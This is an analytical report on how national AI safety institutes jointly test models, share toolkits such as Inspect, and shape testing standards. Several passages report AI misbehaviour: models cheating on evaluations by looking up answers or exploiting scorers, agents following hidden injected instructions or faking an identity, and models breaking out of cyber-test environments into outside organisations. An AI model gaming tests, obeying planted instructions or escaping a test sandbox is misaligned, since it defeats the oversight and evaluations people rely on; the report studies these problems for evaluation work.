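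The Network grew out of agreements between pairs of countries. *AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, describes two of them. Britain and the United States agreed to build sets of tests, try them jointly on publicly accessible models, exchange staff and share information about risks. Britain and Canada formed a similar partnership that included sharing computing power. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU announced a wider network.

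That network started work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member. India has an institute but is not a member, and Germany is represented only through the EU.

NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, writes in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI founded the Network. This is consistent with the Seoul announcement if CAISI turned a political agreement into a working body six months later. NIST also writes that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests.

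CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025, where they confirmed a new name and mandate, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its new mandate focuses on the science of testing, which ten governments can agree on more easily than how much risk to accept.

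The United States has been less active in the joint tests than in setting the Network's direction. It helped lead the first test, contributed a little to the second and did not take part in the third. Britain became the Network's coordinator for 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

### The first two joint tests

The first test, a pilot in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran it on three public sets of questions. The American institute ran one set in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The report mentions "input" from other members but doesn't name them.

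In the second test, in February 2025, members examined whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part, which Singapore led. Britain led a separate part on cyber skills. For the main part, members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Members translated all or part of it from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

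Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. A third AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes checked its judgements. On average, about 85 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Results in the other languages were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of those in English.

Some gaps were larger than the averages suggest. On jailbreaks, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 per cent for one and 14 per cent for the other. So for some kinds of harm, safeguards are not always weaker outside English. Singapore found a more consistent pattern in a separate 2025 exercise covering ten Asia-Pacific languages and nine countries. According to the *Global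 Index on Responsible AI* (2026), testers got round safeguards more often in the regional languages than in English.

The human checks proved necessary. The models often gave a warning and then harmful information, and the AI judge often accepted these answers because of the warning. The judge disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones, which an institute without speakers of those languages could not have noticed.

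Testers also used local knowledge to find faults in the prompts. One prompt treated a poem by T. S. Eliot as protected by copyright. The Canadian testers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so it would not be wrong for a model to help a Canadian copy the poem.

### The July 2025 test of AI agents

The third test was the most ambitious because it examined what models do as well as what they write. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cyber skills.

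For the first part, the testers gave two models simulated tools, such as an email account or a file reader, and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. These were the languages of the second test without Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi. The tasks were of three kinds:

- Some asked directly for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
- Some were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent passed if it did not carry out the hidden instruction.
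- Some were harmless but easy to handle badly. For example, an agent might have to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. It passed if it left the password out or asked what to do.

Most of the tasks came from public collections. Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

The larger, closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent by language. The smaller, open-weight model passed 23 per cent, ranging from 14 to 35. The best result for any language was well below the results of the chat-based test five months earlier. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model.

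The larger model's failures in the other 54 per cent of cases may include refusing harmless requests or being unable to use a tool, as well as behaving dangerously. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks, sometimes because of faults in the tools or translations. The score therefore mixes safety with competence, and a more skilful model could score higher without being more cautious.

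The comparison between languages is also imprecise because each model attempted each task only once in each language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 38 to 54 per cent, so most of the smaller gaps between languages could be due to chance. Seah and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on what the agents did than on the exact scores.

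Their most useful result is that two AI judges disagreed with human markers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Disagreements were generally most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some agents also noticed that the tools were simulated. One filled in an application with a false identity while advising the user to run such simulations responsibly.

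The second part measured how much a test's settings affect the score. AISI, the AI Office and the Australian institute ran the models (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They gave two open-source models 40 professional-level hacking exercises and 79 easier ones, usually with ten attempts at each. Each institute then changed one setting at a time, such as the wording of the instructions, the available tools or the limit on tokens.

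Most of the changes made little difference to the success rate, while the choice of exercises mattered far more. Repeating the exercises was also important, because on about half of the easier ones each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Five attempts gave nearly as precise a result as ten, which helps an institute with little money.

Some of the other lessons are out of date. One model ran out of tokens in 81 per cent of its failed attempts at the harder exercises, but raising its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. Findings about settings apply to the models tested, so members will need to repeat this work as models change.

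### What pooling adds and what members still lack

The joint tests gave every member results it could hardly have produced alone, because no single institute has native speakers of Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu who also know how to judge a model's answers. Common marking guides made the judgements easier to compare. Members could also check one another. In the second test, Japan and Australia ran their own languages again in a slightly different computing environment to see whether the change affected the results.

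However, the work was unevenly divided. Adan and colleagues found that in every joint test the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's part grew from marking answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own system and scored them by its own method. Kenya has no recorded right to run them again. Canada is richer but has no recorded runs either, so national income does not fully explain the division. Both countries may have chosen to specialise, and the reports may describe the lead institutes' work more fully than everyone else's.

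The division matters most when a country wants to investigate something that the leaders do not. Kenya could write a task about a local type of fraud, but it would need Singapore's help to check next year whether newer models do better. The automatic judges were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but no Indian institute took part and Kenya had no control over how the judges worked. Adan and colleagues recommend that each member lead at least one part of a test, get its own access to the models and be free to reuse the material.

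They also examined twelve African evaluation projects, two of which were Kenya's contributions to the joint tests. They judged African teams that designed a test to be at best partly independent if somebody else controlled the computing or the models. This follows in part from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. In one of the more independent projects, which was also cheap, South African universities collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and used them to test language models. They used their own hardware and paid cloud services, and had no dedicated funding. Frontier safety tests cost more, but Kenya could probably afford to repeat its ten fraud tasks on an open-weight model.

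Pooling has not given members access to one another's unreleased models. *AI Safety Institutes* warned in 2024 that commercial secrets, national security and differences in legal mandates would make sharing difficult. Sharing proved difficult in 2026. The EU still had to negotiate with Anthropic itself even though AISI had access to Mythos Preview, and in September the White House tried to delay AISI's access to new models, although CAISI and AISI belong to the same Network.

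### The July 2026 guidance

In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed the Network's first best-practice document. NAAIMES wrote it for third-party evaluators, who test models that others built. Much of it reflects lessons from the joint tests, including the need to check AI judges against human judgment. Evaluators should also keep full records of what the tested model and the judge wrote, and begin with small runs to catch faults before spending much money.

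Some of the advice is useful to institutes that depend on public access. Companies that host the same model can run it in different ways, and some versions perform worse than others, so the document advises evaluators to record which host they used and to compare early results with published scores. It also advises them to score every model's answers in the same way, though they may need to prompt each model differently to find out what it can do.

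The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out safeguard tests, behaviour tests, human uplift studies and most of what is specific to agents. This makes it less useful for influencing developers, because the best-documented changes after AISI's tests were all fixes to safeguards. It also has no section on languages, although the members had listed languages and cultures among their points of agreement in February. Two of their three joint tests were largely about them. AISI writes that the members will turn to agents next.

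American influence is stronger in this document than in the joint tests. The document builds on a draft NIST guide and repeatedly refers readers to it for details. It leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first and whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, which are probably the first questions an institute in Nairobi would ask.

The guidance is not binding, but the EU's code of practice could give it some force. The code expects developers' tests, including those by outside evaluators, to be valid and reproducible. An evaluator that followed the Network's methods could meet those conditions more easily, and a developer would then have a legal reason to take its results seriously.

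### Whether developers changed their models

In the report on the second test, Vij and colleagues include a chapter of lessons for developers. They advise training and testing models on material written in each language, and they criticise the habit of giving a warning before harmful help. They accept that developers may already know about some of these problems, but think the detailed examples in ten languages will still be useful. The chapter does not mention a fix by Mistral or Google.

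The design of the tests makes any such fix hard to trace. Vij and colleagues named the two models but did not say which had done worse, so neither company faced public pressure over its own results. In the agent test, Seah and colleagues did not name the models, so the developers could not have known that the findings concerned their products unless the institutes told them privately. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were also open-weight, so any fix would have had to wait for a later model.

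Later models from both companies may well refuse harmful requests more reliably in Kiswahili, but more Kiswahili in the training data could explain that as easily as the Network's report. To find out whether the report had an effect, the institutes would have to give a developer its own results, ask what it changed, and run the same prompts on its next model. Singapore has published the prompts from the second test, so any institute could run them on newer models now, though it would have to allow for the possibility that developers have since trained on them.

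## Testing toolkits from Singapore and Britain

Britain and Singapore both give away software and guides for testing AI. A developer that tests with another country's software may adopt that country's choices about which tasks to run, how long to let a model work and what to record. But the developer still decides what to do about the results.

### How Inspect runs a test

AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, in May 2024. Inspect's licence lets anyone copy, change or sell it, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. Most tests need the same supporting code to send tasks to a model, mark the answers and keep a record. Inspect supplies this code, so testers can spend their time on the tasks.

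AISI's *Inspect* documentation explains the main parts with a small test of whether a model can work out what people in a story believe:

- A dataset pairs each question with a target answer. In one story, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. The target is "pantry".
- A "solver" sets out how to run the model. In this test, it tells the model to reason step by step, collects the answer and then has the model criticise it.
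- A scorer marks the result. The model may answer in a full sentence, so a second model compares the answer with the target.
- A log records each run, so testers can check afterwards why the model passed or failed.

Inspect also has ready-made tools that let agents run code, edit text and browse the web during tests, and it can keep the agent in a sandbox. Testers can limit how long a run lasts and set rules for which actions need approval. To repeat a test on another company's model, they change the model's name in the command. Inspect works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral, and with open-weight models on the tester's own computers.

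A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests that anyone can run. In its guidance, NAAIMES (2026) expects new outside evaluators to begin with automated tests and assumes they will use existing ones. AISI's choice of tests for the collection may therefore affect what a new institute measures first.

In June 2026 AISI added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to what a testing team needs around the framework. According to *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, it covers isolating dangerous runs, recording and paying for calls to model providers, giving researchers machines and data, and running the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. AISI suggests that organisations could use it to build "their own AISI", and showed it to the other members of the Network in Seoul that July.

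With the Playbook, a new institute doesn't have to work all this out itself, but it still has to find staff, computing power and models. The advice on isolation dates from about five weeks before AISI's own agents approached real people during a test, so anyone using the June version should compare it with the precautions AISI announced in October.

### Singapore's tools for companies that use AI

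Singapore's toolkits come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital and media industries, and its partner, the AI Verify Foundation. The earliest toolkit, AI Verify, includes a checklist of an organisation's processes, based on 11 principles of AI governance. For example, the checklist recommends that organisations regularly test their systems for possible harms.

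Project Moonshot, which IMDA launched as a trial version on 31 May 2024, runs the actual tests. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024), it combines standard sets of questions with red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It can test a model or an application built on one, but EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, describes it as a toolkit for application developers.

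In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how companies test AI products in real use. More than 30 companies took part. IMDA also worked with Singapore Airlines and the testing firm Resaro to test the airline's AI search assistant. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the method so that others can test similar assistants.

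IMDA used lessons from the pilot to write a guide to testing applications. The May 2025 draft covered four risks, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore opens for scrutiny its ‘starter kit’ for generative AI apps*. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026, after a public consultation that drew comments from more than 60 companies. This version, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), covers five risks: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and attacks that use prompts to get round an application's protections.

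Companies first decide which of these risks matter for their product and what score would be good enough. They then test the whole product the way a user would experience it. If it does badly, they test its parts, such as the filters, the standing instructions to the model or the system that looks up documents. To check for bias, a bank could submit the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and see whether the recommendation changes.

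IMDA is adding these tests to Moonshot, along with new ones on Singapore's law and on content that is illegal or offensive in Southeast Asia. Moonshot gives the application a grade from A to E. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the answers, so even a test designed in Singapore may rely on an American model.

| Tool | What it tests or supports | Main users | Aimed at |
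|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect (2024) | Almost any test of a model or agent | Institutes, private evaluators, some developers | Evaluators and frontier developers |
| Engineering Playbook (2026) | The systems needed to run tests | Researchers and new evaluators | Evaluators |
| AI Verify | An organisation's processes for managing AI | Companies that build or use AI | Mostly deploying firms |
| Project Moonshot (2024) | Models and the applications built on them | Application developers | Mostly deploying firms |
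| Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025) | AI products in real use | Companies and specialist testers | Deploying firms |
| Starter Kit (2026) | Five risks in text-based applications | Application developers, testers and compliance staff | Deploying firms |

It makes sense for Singapore to aim its tests at companies that deploy AI, because it has many of them and no frontier developer. An airline, like the contractors that supply chatbots to Japan's government, can add filters or switch models but can't retrain one. If enough customers changed supplier after a Moonshot test, developers would have a commercial reason to improve their models, but neither IMDA nor the foundation reports that this has happened. The Starter Kit is also voluntary and lets each company set its own threshold, so it would put less pressure on developers than a national pass mark could.

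### How a token limit changes the result

Testers have to decide when to stop an agent that has not finished its task, and they usually do this by limiting the tokens it can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows how much the choice of limit can matter.

AISI measured cyber ability by "time horizon", its estimate of the length of task at which a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. It defined a task's length as the time a skilled person would take to complete it. One recent frontier model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when AISI raised the limit per task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. For the best models overall, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14.

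Agents tend to need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these count as failures. For example, no model completed the 20-hour range The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had used the lower limit for its earlier estimate that time horizons double every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60 per cent steeper, time horizons would double about every 2.9 months, but this is only a rough guide because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

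More tokens do not help with everything. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's full paper on the subject, used Inspect to run six models on five public tests outside cyber security. They raised the limits well above those that evaluators usually set:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
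|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain varied widely between models and came from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because evaluators already use generous limits. When AISI instead raised the limit from one million tokens to ten million, performance on software tasks rose by about 25 per cent. HealthBench's usual limit is very low, but raising it still made almost no difference.

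Another important setting is whether the model can try again. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to a question and counted it as solved if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it was not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker quickly finds out whether an attack has worked, but much less so for somebody who asks a medical question and cannot check the reply.

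AISI now tests frontier models at several spending limits and recommends publishing the full curve of results, from low spending to high. METR (2026) similarly suggests that a score alone is enough when extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure must account for spending.

Small institutes would struggle to pay for this. The AISI cyber suite in the study has 71 tasks, and each model attempted each task five times. Testing one model could use up to 890 million tokens with a limit of 2.5 million per attempt, or 17.8 billion with a limit of 50 million. If a million tokens cost a dollar, the maximum cost would rise from about $890 to $17,800. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. It has also released a free tool, optstop, which ends testing once an estimate is precise enough and continues where it is still uncertain.

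A framework's author could have real influence by setting the defaults, because many users will probably accept the limits and methods that come with a test. A better default could improve results in dozens of organisations at once. McFadyen and colleagues themselves used Inspect's default way of handling long runs, which replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary written by the model. AISI says that leading providers are adopting better reporting practices for agents, but it doesn't name them or say that they took the idea from AISI.

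Sharing a framework does not guarantee comparable results. CAISI used Inspect in July 2026 for some of its tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's scores on one popular coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token limits. A prompt that Z.ai recommended raised GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests by 5 to 10 per cent.

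### Who uses Inspect

Evaluators have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research retired its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, saying it had features that would have taken "months to build ourselves". METR runs its evaluations on a platform built on Inspect and contributes code to it. Both organisations now assess models under agreements with frontier developers, so some of that work probably uses British software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes use Inspect and argue that it could become the industry standard with sustained government support.

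CAISI's use of Inspect is a test of whether adoption brings political influence. CAISI was using the British software by early July, but in September the White House asked companies to delay AISI's access to new models. CAISI had little to lose, because AISI cannot withdraw copies of software it has licensed for anyone to use.

There is less evidence that developers use Inspect. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI risks, compared what eight developers had disclosed about their dangerous-capability tests by late 2025. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists Inspect for only one of them, xAI. Other developers may use it without saying so.

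Anthropic has certainly used Inspect indirectly. According to The Decoder, it built Petri, which simulates a whole environment around a model, on Inspect. Anthropic says it has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research, and later for its simulations of GPT-6 Astra. xAI built an internal auditing tool from a later version of Petri.

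This change in developers' test methods could count as influence if it would not have happened without AISI, but Anthropic and xAI could probably have built similar tools on other software. If Apollo's experience is typical, Inspect saved them months of work. Anthropic chose which behaviours Petri would test for, and AISI had no veto.

Anthropic has since handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would regard the results as neutral. Meridian Labs is a non-profit founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. Its *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with AISI's red team. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself. This broad ownership makes the tools easier for rival companies and governments to trust, but leaves Britain with less control over them.

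### What xAI did with the results

xAI's reports are a good example of the difference between using a tool and letting its results affect a decision. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says that xAI used Inspect to run Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and that Grok 4 solved 43 per cent of them. xAI concluded that the model's policy of refusing harmful requests was enough protection against cyber misuse, because models were still much weaker than human professionals at complete attacks.

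AISI supplied the software, but xAI chose the exercises, the settings and the level of risk it would accept. The card gives no token limit, so readers can't tell whether 43 per cent was close to the highest score Grok 4 could reach.

Grok 4.20 scored 53 per cent the following spring, equivalent to about four more exercises. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does not mention Inspect, and argues that the model did not substantially increase cyber risk because it was no better than the best existing models. That is a weak standard, because every developer just behind the leader could make the same argument, however dangerous the leading models became.

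Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4 on two other public tests. In AgentHarm, which measures whether agents help with crimes such as fraud, Grok 4 went along with 14 per cent of the malicious tasks and Grok 4.20 with 30 per cent. In AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in material an agent reads, the attacks' success rate rose from 2 to 33 per cent. xAI added protective instructions when it tested Grok 4, and the set-up for Grok 4.20 may have been different, so the model itself may not have become that much worse. xAI said it would explore further protections and released Grok 4.20.

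The public tests had some value here, because outsiders could see the apparent decline only by comparing results from the same tests in two reports. But nobody outside xAI could use the comparison to delay the release.

### Selective reporting and training towards the test

Because open tools are free, a developer can run many tests and publish only the ones that make its model look safe, or it can choose to run none. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no disclosed cyber tests from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Inspect had been available for more than a year by then, so their failure to publish results was evidently not due to a lack of software.

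Z.ai still had not published cyber or safeguard results for GLM-5.2 in 2026, but CAISI could run those tests itself because the model was open-weight. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to help in ten tasks that involved developing working attacks. Outside testing like this is the best answer to selective reporting. It requires access to the model, regardless of who wrote the testing software.

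A developer can also train a model on a public test, or on very similar material, until the score is a poor measure of wider ability. CAISI therefore keeps some tasks private. On a well-known public coding test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 42 and 61 per cent. The wider gap on PortBench is consistent with training towards public tests but doesn't prove it, because the two tests measure different skills.

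A model that never saw a test in training may still find the answers while taking it. In a review of its own logs published in late 2025, CAISI found that some models had looked up published solutions online and others had satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task as intended. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of the tests, but attempts were much more common.

The people who maintain these tests have responded by restricting internet access, repairing scorers that models have exploited and writing new tasks. AISI has released Inspect Scout and Transect to help testers go through long logs and spot suspicious runs. Petri's latest version can use a model's real instructions and supporting software, which makes it harder for the model to detect a simulation.

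Outsiders cannot check whether private tasks are fair, but evaluators can reduce this problem by running the tasks in public software, so that others can at least inspect the method. Kenya's institute, for example, could write new fraud tasks for Inspect, keep them secret and run them on each new open-weight model without waiting for Singapore. With a closed model, it would have to send the tasks to the developer's servers, and either trust the developer not to train on them or keep writing new ones.

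## Standards bodies and the rules on how to test

A developer that tests with Inspect still chooses its own tasks, token limits and pass mark. A technical standard could settle some of those choices for every developer, and countries without a frontier developer have votes in the bodies that write standards. Those bodies have written rules for how a company should manage AI and plan a test, but they have not set a pass mark for frontier models.

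### How a standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the main global standards bodies. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. ISO and IEC share a committee on AI, SC 42, whose work includes testing AI systems, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1.

Work on a standard starts with a proposal, usually from a national body or a working group. On ISO's *New Work Item Proposal* form, the proposer says how advanced any existing draft is and picks a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months. A standard on how organisations manage themselves needs a separate justification. If the member countries vote to go ahead, they nominate experts, who write the text in a working group led by a convenor. A project editor looks after the draft. After a round of comments, the countries vote on the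 draft.

Each country has one vote. To pass at that stage, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 30 active countries vote and no others do, eight can block a draft, so the United States would need seven allies to block one.

One proposal on generative AI shows how this process could affect frontier developers. Its sponsors told ISO that no standard defined the responsibilities of the various companies behind a generative AI system. They thought it inefficient to hold a company responsible for risks it could not control. A contractor that builds a chatbot for a Japanese ministry on an American model, for example, cannot control every risk that comes from the model.

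### How a voluntary text gains force

ISO standards are voluntary, but they gain force when legislators, customers, insurers or trade judges rely on them.

European law uses standards most directly. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. It may instead ignore the standard and interpret the law for itself, as the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains, but without that presumption.

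California's Senate Bill 53 uses standards more loosely. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. A testing clause in an ISO standard could therefore affect Anthropic and OpenAI, although a developer might describe making very little use of it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance around the world.

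Customers can require a standard by contract. Japan's officials test the AI systems they buy, but a government without testers could instead ask suppliers for a certificate from an independent firm that has audited them against a standard. Insurers can also charge companies without a certificate more, or refuse to cover them. American fire insurers backed the early testing of electrical goods at Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, but they had data from many past fires. Insurers have few past claims to help them price the risk of a frontier model being misused, or decide which tests justify a discount.

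These pressures can reinforce one another. Schwab and colleagues cite Hodes, who argued in 2026 that the most realistic path is "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become common assessments and market expectations that work much like regulation.

Trade law gives governments another reason to use international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. Peru used this rule to challenge the European Communities, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, such as the country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's appeal judges ruled for Peru, finding that the European Communities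 should have based their regulation on that standard.

The same rule could protect a country such as Chile. If Chile required safety tests that followed an ISO standard, the requirement would be presumed not to be an unnecessary barrier to trade, and the United States would have to prove otherwise. A stricter test of Chile's own design would be easier to challenge. But the agreement covers goods, and most people use frontier models as an online service, so it may not apply. It also offers no protection until an international standard for testing frontier models exists.

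### Who votes and who drafts

The United States holds the most prominent posts in SC 42. The committee's first chair, the American Wael William Diab, was still chair in October 2024, and the American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat.

Countries other than the United States and China do much of the drafting. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reappointed people to 27 editing posts, 23 of them from these countries, according to its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Britain, Germany and Japan had four posts each, South Korea had three, Canada and India had two each, and Australia, Austria, France and Sweden had one each. The United States and China had two each.

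The United States can also lose votes. SC 42 went ahead with five proposals despite American objections at its two meetings in 2024. Three had Indian editors, one had a Chinese editor and one had a South Korean editor. Australia and Britain also opposed one of the proposals with an Indian editor, a specification for assessing the reliability of AI systems. Each vote only sent a proposal to a further ballot, so the United States may have won later. The American and Chinese members also work together. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) names one expert from each country to edit a proposed standard on measuring AI performance.

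An editor's country is weak evidence of whose interests the editor represents. Many experts work for large companies, which can afford to send staff to meetings for three years and have offices in many member countries. SC 42's resolutions list each editor's country but not their employer, so employees of American technology companies may hold some of the 23 posts.

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write harmonised standards when the European Commission requests them, and the votes of larger countries count for more. The make-up of their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is also disputed. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant preparing a report on AI standards questioned the Commission in the winter of 2024–25 about the mix of experts in JTC 21 and about transparency at CEN and CENELEC.

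Frontier developers also write their own guidance, which countries don't vote on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published at least 16 papers between October 2023 and February 2026, on subjects such as biosafety thresholds and third-party assessment. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers test whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or advanced cyberattacks, or act autonomously in dangerous ways. That paper is much closer to AISI's work than anything SC 42 has produced.

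| Forum | Who decides | Who drafts | How the text gains force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National bodies, one vote each | Experts the national bodies nominate, many of them company staff | Certification, contracts, laws that refer to it, trade rules |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national bodies, with more weight for larger countries | Experts the national bodies nominate, at the Commission's request | Citation in the EU's Official Journal |
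| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Developers' staff | Members choose to follow it; California's law also refers to industry best practice |

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is probably the best-known AI standard. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* describes it as a set of requirements for setting up, running and improving an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to control its AI work. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) adds that it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI.

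An auditor might ask who at a company decides whether a model is safe to release, what evidence that person has to see, and whether the company followed this procedure for its latest models. A company with no procedure should fail, but one that releases a model capable of breaking into corporate networks could pass if it assessed the risk and recorded its reasons. The standard therefore certifies the company's management and sets no limit that a frontier model could fail.

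Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a 42001 certificate. By the summer of 2026, its models had broken into three outside organisations during cyber tests. The certified procedures may have helped Anthropic investigate and report the incidents, but the certificate did not guarantee that its models would stay inside a test environment.

No single country can clearly take credit for 42001. Paul Cotton of Canada convened the working group responsible for it from the group's creation until the end of 2024. SC 42's 2024 resolutions came after its experts had finished the standard and don't name who proposed or edited it, but they do name the editors of companion documents. Yonosuke Harada of Japan was preparing guidance on auditing against 42001. Two Germans were editing other documents, Susanne Kuch the requirements for firms that issue certificates and Peter Deussen a standard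 on assessing an AI system's impact. Kuch's document may be the most important of these for frontier developers, because a certificate is worth little if the auditor knows nothing about frontier models.

CEN-CENELEC sent 42001 for comment as a possible European standard in November 2025, with publication listed for January 2028. It would become a harmonised standard only if the Commission then cited it in the Official Journal.

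### The standards on testing

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 and SC 7, the ISO and IEC committee for software engineering, were already drafting a joint specification on testing AI when SC 7 proposed another on testing machine learning. In April 2024, SC 42 objected that the two specifications overlapped significantly. It preferred to stop the new project or, failing that, to give it to the committees' joint working group.

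That October, the joint group recommended a series called "Testing of AI", and SC 42 approved it, with Germany abstaining. Part 2 gives an overview of testing AI systems, and Part 3 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its intended use). Adam Leon Smith of Britain convenes the group. Jonghong Jeon of South Korea was editing the joint draft that probably became Part 2, and Raghavendra Bhat of India co-edited the document that became Part 3. Middle powers can therefore claim more credit for these two texts than for 42001.

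Both parts cover how to plan and carry out tests on AI systems of all kinds, most of which are nothing like a frontier model. Neither sets a limit on what a model may be able to do. Another SC 42 project, ISO/IEC 23282, covers language systems and sets requirements for how testers apply numerical measures. But those measures rate the quality of a system's answers, so a model that gave accurate instructions for making a weapon could score well.

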